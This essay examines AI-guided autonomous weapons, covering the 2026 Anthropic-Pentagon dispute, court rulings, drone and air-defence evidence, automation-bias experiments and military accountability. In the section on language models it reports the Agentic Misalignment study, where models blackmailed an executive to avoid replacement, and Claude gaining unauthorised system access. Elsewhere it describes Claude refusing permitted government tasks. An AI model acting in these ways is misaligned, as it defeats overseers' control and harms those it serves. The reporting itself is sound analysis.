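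Michael's remaining worry was that Claude might refuse an order. He told Fortune (2026) that he had wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next fight. At the time, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work.

Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. This democratic argument is strong against a company that tries to direct particular operations, but weaker against a supplier that won't sell its product for a job it thinks the product will fail at. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

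But Michael's examples show a real problem with exceptions. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Nobody could do that in 90 seconds. Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks, and a standing exception for missile defence would have avoided the problem. Even the ICRC would allow such defences within limits, so the two sides may have been closer on missile defence than their public statements suggested.

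Amodei and Michael were both arguing about reliability. Amodei feared that a weapon would fire when it shouldn't, and Michael feared that it would fail to fire when needed. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other.

The Pentagon is also in more of a hurry. In the January memo that demanded "any lawful use", the Department of War (2026) wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting AI to do what people intend.) Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Delay can lead to deaths if an enemy gets better weapons first, so there is a case for moving fast. But 30 days is very little time to test a model for work in which failures are rare and deadly.

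Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. OpenAI announced that its agreement still ruled out directing autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* casts doubt on the value of this restriction, because the remedy OpenAI named for a violation was to end the contract. Anthropic's terms had a similar weakness, since the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits.

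### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the government had never publicly applied this label to an American firm. Hegseth used two laws to impose the label, so on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

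Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the model doesn't change by itself. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

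Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, which dates from 2018. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that two of the three judges thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

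The rulings conflict less on the technical facts than they seem to. A company that can't change an installed model may still have trained it to refuse certain requests, and the appeals judges observed that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted. Lin had looked at one such case from 2025, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude could safely control a weapon. The appeals court left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance such risks.

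On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. A few days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

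The military has been replacing Claude. By 10 September, it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to Constantin (2026), *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow. So even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may already depend on other models and will need to know how reliable they are.

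### Libya and Ukraine

Reliable evidence from wars is scarce because armies keep their software secret and manufacturers advertise theirs. The 2021 United Nations report on the Kargu-2 in Libya, for example, did not attribute any death to a drone attacking without a link to an operator.

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it concerns software that does one part of the job. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said that existing systems have only "task-level autonomy", such as tracking a target or steering the last stretch towards it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* likewise found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. Software for steering the last stretch has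 spread quickly, though. According to the newsletter Trench Art, small Ukrainian attack drones began getting it on a large scale in 2025, and larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

Autonomous navigation software for drones seems to work. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that it makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. If one in five manually flown drones reached its target, three or four in five would do so with the software. Strikes succeed more often because the pilot needs less skill and the drone can keep flying when the enemy jams its radio. But a person still chooses the target in these strikes, so the estimate doesn't measure how often software would choose the right one by itself.

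Officials' numbers can also be misread. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports a Ukrainian minister's claim that a new interceptor automated 95% of an attack on a Russian Shahed drone. That figure is the share of the work the machine did, not its success rate. An operator chose the Shahed with one click.

The strongest candidate for a fully autonomous killing is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small Russian winged drone flew towards a petrol station and hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, says that Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and the wreckage from several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*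 (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer inside, with unencrypted object-recognition software that they could still read. Nvidia doesn't sell this computer in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resellers do.

The deaths and the hardware are well established, but the conclusion that the software chose the petrol station comes from investigators on one side of the war. Investigators can tell from the code what a drone was able to recognise, but it is harder to prove from wreckage that no operator picked the target before launch or during the flight. If the investigators are right, the case is also evidence against the technology's reliability, since the drone missed its apparent target and killed three people who were not fighting.

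### Accidents with automatic air defences

Automatic air defences have a longer record, and supporters of autonomy often cite them as a success. They have shot down many missiles that no human could have stopped in time, but they have also hit the wrong targets.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The frigate Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

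The worst modern failures involved the Patriot, an American missile battery, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

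The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed these accidents in a 2005 report. It found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles at the places the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriot units in the field, up to 60 of them, had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

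In 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise in South Africa. Critics often cite the accident, but it is less relevant than it sounds because the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, not the gun's computer, as some early reports had.

### Why a good test score can mislead

The Patriot accidents illustrate a general problem with test scores. Suppose the software on the brigade's drones flags 95% of tanks as targets and wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. Its developers test it on equal numbers of each. The brigade then sends the drones into a valley where 10 tanks have mixed with 490 cars, lorries and tractors.

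| | Test | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 500 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 490 |
| Tanks flagged, on average | 475 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged, on average | 10 | 9.8 |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are tanks | 97.9% | 49.2% |

The software works exactly as well in the valley as it did in the test, and its overall accuracy is slightly higher. Yet about half the vehicles it would attack are civilian, because civilian vehicles are so much more common there. An army can't judge a weapon from one accuracy figure without knowing what else will be in the area.

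The developers could make the software more cautious. If a stricter setting flagged only 70% of tanks and 0.1% of civilian vehicles, the drones would attack about 7 tanks and, on average, 0.5 civilian vehicles, but the other three tanks would reach the river crossing. Choosing a setting means trading off the error Amodei fears against the one Michael fears, and the right choice depends on how bad each would be.

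The example also assumes that error rates stay the same outside the test, but they often change. Defense One reported in 2021 on an experimental US Air Force program for detecting missiles. The program did well on images taken from an oblique angle, but on images from almost directly overhead it was right only about 25% of the time, while it estimated its own accuracy at 90%. Holding fire whenever confidence was low would not have made a weapon using this program safe, because the program rarely reported low confidence.

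Recognition software has improved since then, but its performance still depends on conditions. According to CSIS, Ukrainian drones can recognise targets from up to 2 km away in ideal conditions and from about 1 km on average in combat. CSIS also finds that the software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but only if developers keep retraining it on new data from the front as the enemy adapts.

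People can also defeat a system in ways its designers did not anticipate. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching US marines, then asked eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across 300 metres of ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot would presumably also have missed a child in a cardboard box, and a weapon can't avoid civilians it fails to detect.

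Rare errors are hard to measure even under good conditions. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 times would take around 3,000 trials without a mistake. Each trial should resemble a real battle, and a major software update could mean repeating them all.

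Finally, machines of the same type make the same mistakes. If one tired gunner misjudges a lorry, the gunner beside him may still judge it correctly, but a thousand drones with identical software could all misjudge it, and keep doing so until somebody noticed.

### Compared with whom?

None of this shows that soldiers would do better. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths. In August 2021, an American drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew had far more time than most soldiers get, but they still interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected.

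Such cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but they don't give a rate to compare with a machine's. The Gulf War figure is a share of deaths, and nobody can convert it into errors per attack without knowing how many correct decisions the same troops made. The military first announced the Kabul strike as a success, and admitted that the victims were civilians only after journalists investigated it. Other mistakes may never have become known.

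Whether the software's 2% error rate in the valley is good or bad depends on how often human crews would make the same mistake. If drone crews would wrongly flag 5% of the civilian vehicles, using the software would spare about 15 of them. If crews would wrongly flag only 0.5%, using the software would endanger seven more. A fair comparison would use crews like the ones the weapon would replace, and would give them and the software the same footage, time limit and mixture of tanks and tractors.

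Skeptics can reply that whoever wants to field these weapons should have to prove them reliable. That seems right for weapons that search for people or vehicles. It is less clear for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because the alternative to an imperfect gun may be no defence at all.

### Language models since February

Amodei's claim was about frontier models, so tests of those models are the most direct evidence on it, and the tests on military rules are fairly encouraging. In WARBENCH, the test based on real conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of relevant decisions. It was one of Anthropic's newest models when Amodei wrote. That rate may be good enough for an adviser whose work a lawyer checks, but a weapon that did no better would break the law in about 8 of every 100 such decisions. Drinkall's simulated crises, in which every model chose some civilian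 targets, used older models, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

A weapon also has to stay within its orders, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had 16 models from several companies handle email at an imaginary firm. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. These models are also well over a year old. But the experiment showed that a model can identify an action as wrong and still take it, a failure that a test of its knowledge of the law of war would not detect.

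Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. An army would want to understand such failures before giving similar software control of a weapon, though they don't mean that a model would fire on the wrong target.

Companies have released considerably stronger models since February, which would probably make fewer legal errors than Opus 4.6 did. For some tasks, Amodei's claim may already be out of date. But no public test appears to have put one of these models in charge of a weapon, with real sensors and an enemy trying to fool it, and compared the results with those of trained crews. The Pentagon therefore can't point to public evidence that a frontier model is ready, and Anthropic can't show that one would do worse than soldiers. Amodei's other condition was proper oversight, which a more capable model doesn't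 provide by itself.

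## Does human approval give control, and who answers for a wrongful attack?

Every side in this dispute wants people to control the use of force, whether by judging each attack, deciding before launch or approving a machine's plan. But a person can take part in an attack while controlling very little of it. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, even though an automatic switch could do the same thing.

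### Two conditions for control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a well-known philosophical account from Delft University of Technology of what control requires, starts from a theory of free will. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process fails to respond to reasons when, for example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces sees every reason to run into the street and help someone but is unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to weapons by treating a weapon and the people who design and use it as one process.

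Their first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants the drones to hold fire when children are near the tanks, the drones meet the condition only if, in a wide range of situations, they would hold fire whenever children were there and would not detect children who weren't there. A good test record isn't enough. One image program learned to tell wolves from huskies and did well on its pictures, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

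The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume the commander will handle the moral decisions. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so there is a responsibility gap.

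Tracing allows people to exercise control long before a weapon fires. A drunk driver can't control his car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Asaro's demand for a decision close to each attack is therefore stricter than the Delft account. Mark Roorda, by contrast, argues that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. He says a commander who follows them will use the weapon only where it behaves as intended, and one who ignores them is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can come early, but they doubt that following a procedure ensures that a general understands the weapon. The general would have to judge, among other things, whether it can operate within the law in that particular place, whether his staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could take it over.

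Control in this sense doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town may have full control of it, and that control is why he is guilty of a war crime.

The account also leaves open whose reasons count, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about a particular weapon. The reasons may be a designer's or a legislator's, which suits the TNO scheme. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a building that a missile is about to hit. The missile might abort, or work out which corner to strike to do less harm, faster than any person could. Devitt asks whether people would still control the missile, and suggests that its better knowledge might justify using it even if they did not. On the Delft account, people probably would still control it if the commander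 wanted to spare the child and somebody understood that the missile might change its aim.

Verdiesen doubts that "control" is the right word. Engineers and soldiers normally use it for the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and Verdiesen says nobody has that power once an autonomous weapon is on its way. This claim is too strong for weapons that an operator can recall, but it is a fair reason to want the institutions Verdiesen proposes, which would supervise these weapons and demand explanations afterwards.

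### How people treat a machine's advice

A commander who approves a machine's plan has to be able to disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, could make approval worthless. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is the rejection of machine advice that deserves trust.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each target as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the pictures without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers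 had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said it could be wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
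| Changed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants were right less than half the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

Changing one's mind can be sensible, though. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. Given that belief, the participant should switch when they disagree, because the odds favour the robot by about two to one (0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 against 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13). The participants' mistake was to believe in the robot's ability without any evidence of it. The online group rated that ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

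The participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't easily discover that the robot was guessing. Commanders would normally see test results before using a weapon. The participants weren't soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The experiments show how readily people trust a machine they know nothing about, which is a good reason not to give commanders an untested one.

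An earlier study was closer to a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds an AI program or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They did so 23% of the time, much less often than in Holbrook's experiments, but the figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them.

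After AI advice, the estimated chance that people changed their answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the differences are modest, and the study counted a change the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the figures are a better measure of how much people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

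Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. As shares of all trials, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

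This is encouraging for armies, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain it. But the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. In the researchers' statistical model, however, practice scores did not predict the errors, which counts somewhat against recognition skill as the explanation. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

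Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably inflated because the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. People who were already right and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If every easy round with AI advice counted, the public sample should have produced about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials, which is close to the 1,592 the paper reports. A true rate of 45% would be a serious fault, because ignoring a machine that is right can also kill people, as it did on the USS Vincennes.

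Advice can also change how people value lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then advised them to protect civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again.

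The study had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked twice. The result still matters for the TNO scheme, in which the system explains its plan before the commander decides, because an explanation can work as advice. A commander who adopts the system's weighting of civilian lives while reading its explanation is a poor check on that weighting.

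More accurate machines may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks, 10 of them wrong, and its commander catches half of those, so five wrong attacks go ahead. Engineers then improve the system until only 4 in 100 are wrong, but the commander now trusts it and catches none, so all four go ahead. The improvement has saved lives, but the commander's approval no longer prevents any wrong attacks.

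Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Thinking first may not be enough, because in all of these experiments people chose an answer before the advice arrived, and many still deferred to the machine.

### Lavender

Critics of quick human approval most often cite a case from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark people for assassination. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. One source called the humans a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, reported that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from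 1 to 100, that the list reached as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew the program was only 90% accurate.

If that means one marked person in ten was not a militant, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking that each target is a man would remove some women and children from the list, but not male civilians.

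The Israeli army denied most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who is one. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

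The accounts may conflict partly because the army described what its analysts must do, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, accepts that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems, but argues that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

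That correction changes who would be at fault. If officers approved names because they had stopped thinking, the problem was automation bias, and better training or a slower pace might have helped. If their superiors knowingly accepted a high error rate, the problem was the superiors' policy. The program might even have been under human control on the Delft account, because it did what senior commanders wanted. Knowing that a human approved every target does not tell us which explanation is right.

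Lavender would also probably fall outside most proposed bans on autonomous weapons, because it recommended people as targets but did not fire at them.

### Sparrow's argument

When nobody has enough control over an attack, perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Robert Sparrow used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence deliberately bombing enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow considers who could be tried in the pilot's place.

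He first considers whether the programmer is to blame. If the maker warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk when it used the weapon. If the aircraft learns from experience, its designers can't predict what it will do, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commander who sent the aircraft could also be held responsible. Officers already take responsibility for stray shells because they chose to fire them. But Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair as machines gain independence, because the more the aircraft chooses targets for its own reasons, the less the commander's orders explain what it did.

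The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, so switching off a computer punishes nobody. A machine that could suffer would be so much like a person that sending it to war would raise the same moral worries as sending a soldier.

Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, so using such weapons is wrong. He argues that fighting justly requires that somebody can answer for the deaths, because an army that doesn't care who answers for killing its enemies treats them like vermin. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who are old enough to choose whom to shoot but too young to be fully responsible for it.

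The argument works only for a narrow range of machines, those independent enough that no human is to blame for what they do but not advanced enough to take the blame themselves. Most present weapons are too simple. A commander who launches a Harpy knows it will dive at radars, so he can be held responsible for launching it near a civilian airport. The argument is more convincing for a system that keeps learning during a mission, a type of system the ICRC would ban anyway.

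### Who could fill the gap

Supporters of existing law usually reply that the commander remains responsible. International law already makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits machines badly because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. Under a simpler version, the commander is responsible for his own decision to use the weapon. That covers an officer who sends a swarm into a crowded market, but not one who picked a tested weapon, followed the rules and still killed a family.

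The last case may not be a gap, because it may be nobody's fault, as when an extreme storm brings down Simpson and Müller's well-built bridge. Ordinary weapons also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime. People made every decision in the 2021 Kabul drone strike, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Sparrow's first premise therefore seems too strong, unless he would also condemn much of ordinary warfare. But the bridge comparison holds only if somebody set a proper standard for the weapon and can answer for that standard.

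Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have suggested that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Punishing that person for something nobody could foresee looks like scapegoating, but the arrangement would give one powerful person a strong reason to insist on more tests. It would also help meet the tracing condition, which requires someone to know beforehand that others will blame them.

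Marcus Schulzke prefers to share responsibility among the people who shape what the weapon does, including the political and military leaders who decide where it operates. This describes modern war more accurately, but it raises the problem of many hands. If ten people each make a small, excusable mistake, together they may cause a massacre. Sparrow worried that no human had enough influence over the machine, and here the influence is spread among so many people that none had enough to deserve serious punishment.

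Another reply, from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, is that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. Space law has a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for the damage if it falls on someone's house, and the owner doesn't have to prove negligence. A similar rule for weapons would help victims more than a long search for a guilty engineer, and would give governments a financial reason to buy reliable machines.

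State liability is hard to enforce, since few courts will hear a foreign villager's claim against an army. The money would also come from taxpayers, and compensation would not satisfy someone who believes that a person must answer for every killing. Even so, state liability combined with prosecution of reckless individuals would deal with most of the practical problem. It would leave a smaller moral problem, which armies already have without autonomous weapons.

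### One wrongful strike

Elands and colleagues divide roles among the legislature, commander, manufacturer and courts, and expect this division to show who was responsible for an unlawful attack. A hypothetical case can test whether it would.

The brigade's system finds a lorry carrying long tubes beside a farmhouse. It estimates an 80% chance that the lorry is a rocket launcher and a 1 in 8 chance that a family of four is at home. The commander has assigned 10 points to destroying a launcher, and the legislature has assigned −10 to each civilian death. Striking scores 0.8 × 10 − 10 × 4 × 1/8 = 8 − 5 = 3, more than the 0 for breaking off. The commander reads the explanation for 30 seconds and approves. The tubes turn out to be irrigation pipes, and the strike kills all four family members.

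Investigators learn that the manufacturer had tested the software in a desert, where few lorries carry pipes. In farmland the estimate should have been 40%. With the recorded numbers, they can change one input at a time and see what the system would have done:

| What changes | Score for striking | Does the system propose a strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 − 5 = 3 | Yes |
| The software estimates 40% instead of 80% | 4 − 5 = −1 | No |
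| The legislature subtracts 20 points per death | 8 − 10 = −2 | No |
| The commander gives 5 points for a launcher | 4 − 5 = −1 | No |

No court gets evidence this clear when a commander has weighed everything in his head. But the table doesn't show who is to blame. The manufacturer, the legislature and the commander could each have prevented the deaths, and the commander could also have used his veto. The court still has to decide what each of them should have done.

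The manufacturer is the obvious party to blame for the wrong estimate. But in the TNO scheme the military authorities supply scenarios for the tests, so the manufacturer can blame the army if they supplied only desert scenarios. American law also often protects a contractor that followed detailed government specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

The commander would say that the system reported 80%. An attack's legality depends on the information reasonably available beforehand, a point the IDF also made in its reply about Lavender. His defence would depend on whether he should have spent longer than 30 seconds, or asked how the software performed on farms. Legislators are usually immune from prosecution for how they vote, and only their own voters could remove them. A weight of 10 may also have been defensible.

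Perhaps nobody would go to prison. The case also fits the Delft description of a responsibility gap. The engineers knew about the desert tests but left the decision to the commander, who accepted responsibility without knowing about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must make it practical for users to check whether a system will let them do their duty. A warning on the commander's screen that the system had never been tested on farmland would have been a start. One named officer could also be required to certify that the tests matched the place where the brigade would fight.

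The TNO division therefore helps most with the many-hands problem, because it records what each contributor did. It can't turn several small faults into one large one, and it works only if somebody has assigned the duty to notice problems that no role covers.

### The price of a veto

The scheme's accountability rule could weaken the human control that the rest of the scheme depends on. The commander may veto a plan, but Elands and colleagues would hold anyone who intervenes against the system's plans accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or military authorities. That person might have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities. The commander at the farmhouse would know this during the 30 seconds he has to decide.

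If the commander approves the strike and the lorry turns out to be harmless, he can share the blame with the manufacturer, the army and the legislature, but if he vetoes it and the lorry fires rockets, he has to explain himself alone. Suppose a wrong approval would bring him 2 units of trouble and a wrong veto 10. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong about the lorry. If he considered only his own interests, he would veto when 2*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* above 83%. If both mistakes brought him equal trouble, he would veto above 50%. The true chance in farmland was 60%, so he would approve the strike even if he guessed that chance exactly.

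The costs are invented, and the experiments on automation bias did not test legal penalties. But most of Holbrook's participants gave way to a robot whose advice was random, even though they had nothing to fear from resisting it. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This normally gives an officer who holds fire some protection, and the TNO rule would remove part of it.

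The researchers' reason for the rule is that a legislature's values would mean little if any officer could ignore them without explanation, and some officers would override the system out of anger or prejudice. But officers with good reasons for an override still have something to fear, because they know that a long investigation can damage a career even if it ends in acquittal.

The rule would be safer if it treated the two kinds of override differently. An officer who orders an attack that the system rejected should have to justify it fully. One who stops an attack could just record a reason, and answer for it only if there were signs of bad faith. Some of these vetoes would be mistakes that lead to deaths, perhaps among the brigade's own soldiers, but stricter demands would discourage officers from using the veto.

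Officers should also have to give reasons for approving a plan, so that agreeing is not the easy option. An army could then measure whether requiring approval stops bad plans. Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. In exercises, an army could similarly hide bad plans among good ones and count how many its commanders stop. If commanders approve nine out of ten bad plans, the army should not call their approval control.

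## Can states agree on limits and keep them?

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces, and a Dutch ethical goal function would bind only Dutch ones. An army that limits its own weapons may still face an enemy that doesn't, so most governments want common rules. They have been discussing such rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. So far they have agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of ways to control them, but not on a treaty.

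### One objection is enough

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its main text is mostly procedure, and the limits are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A country that joins can choose which protocols to accept, as long as it accepts at least two.

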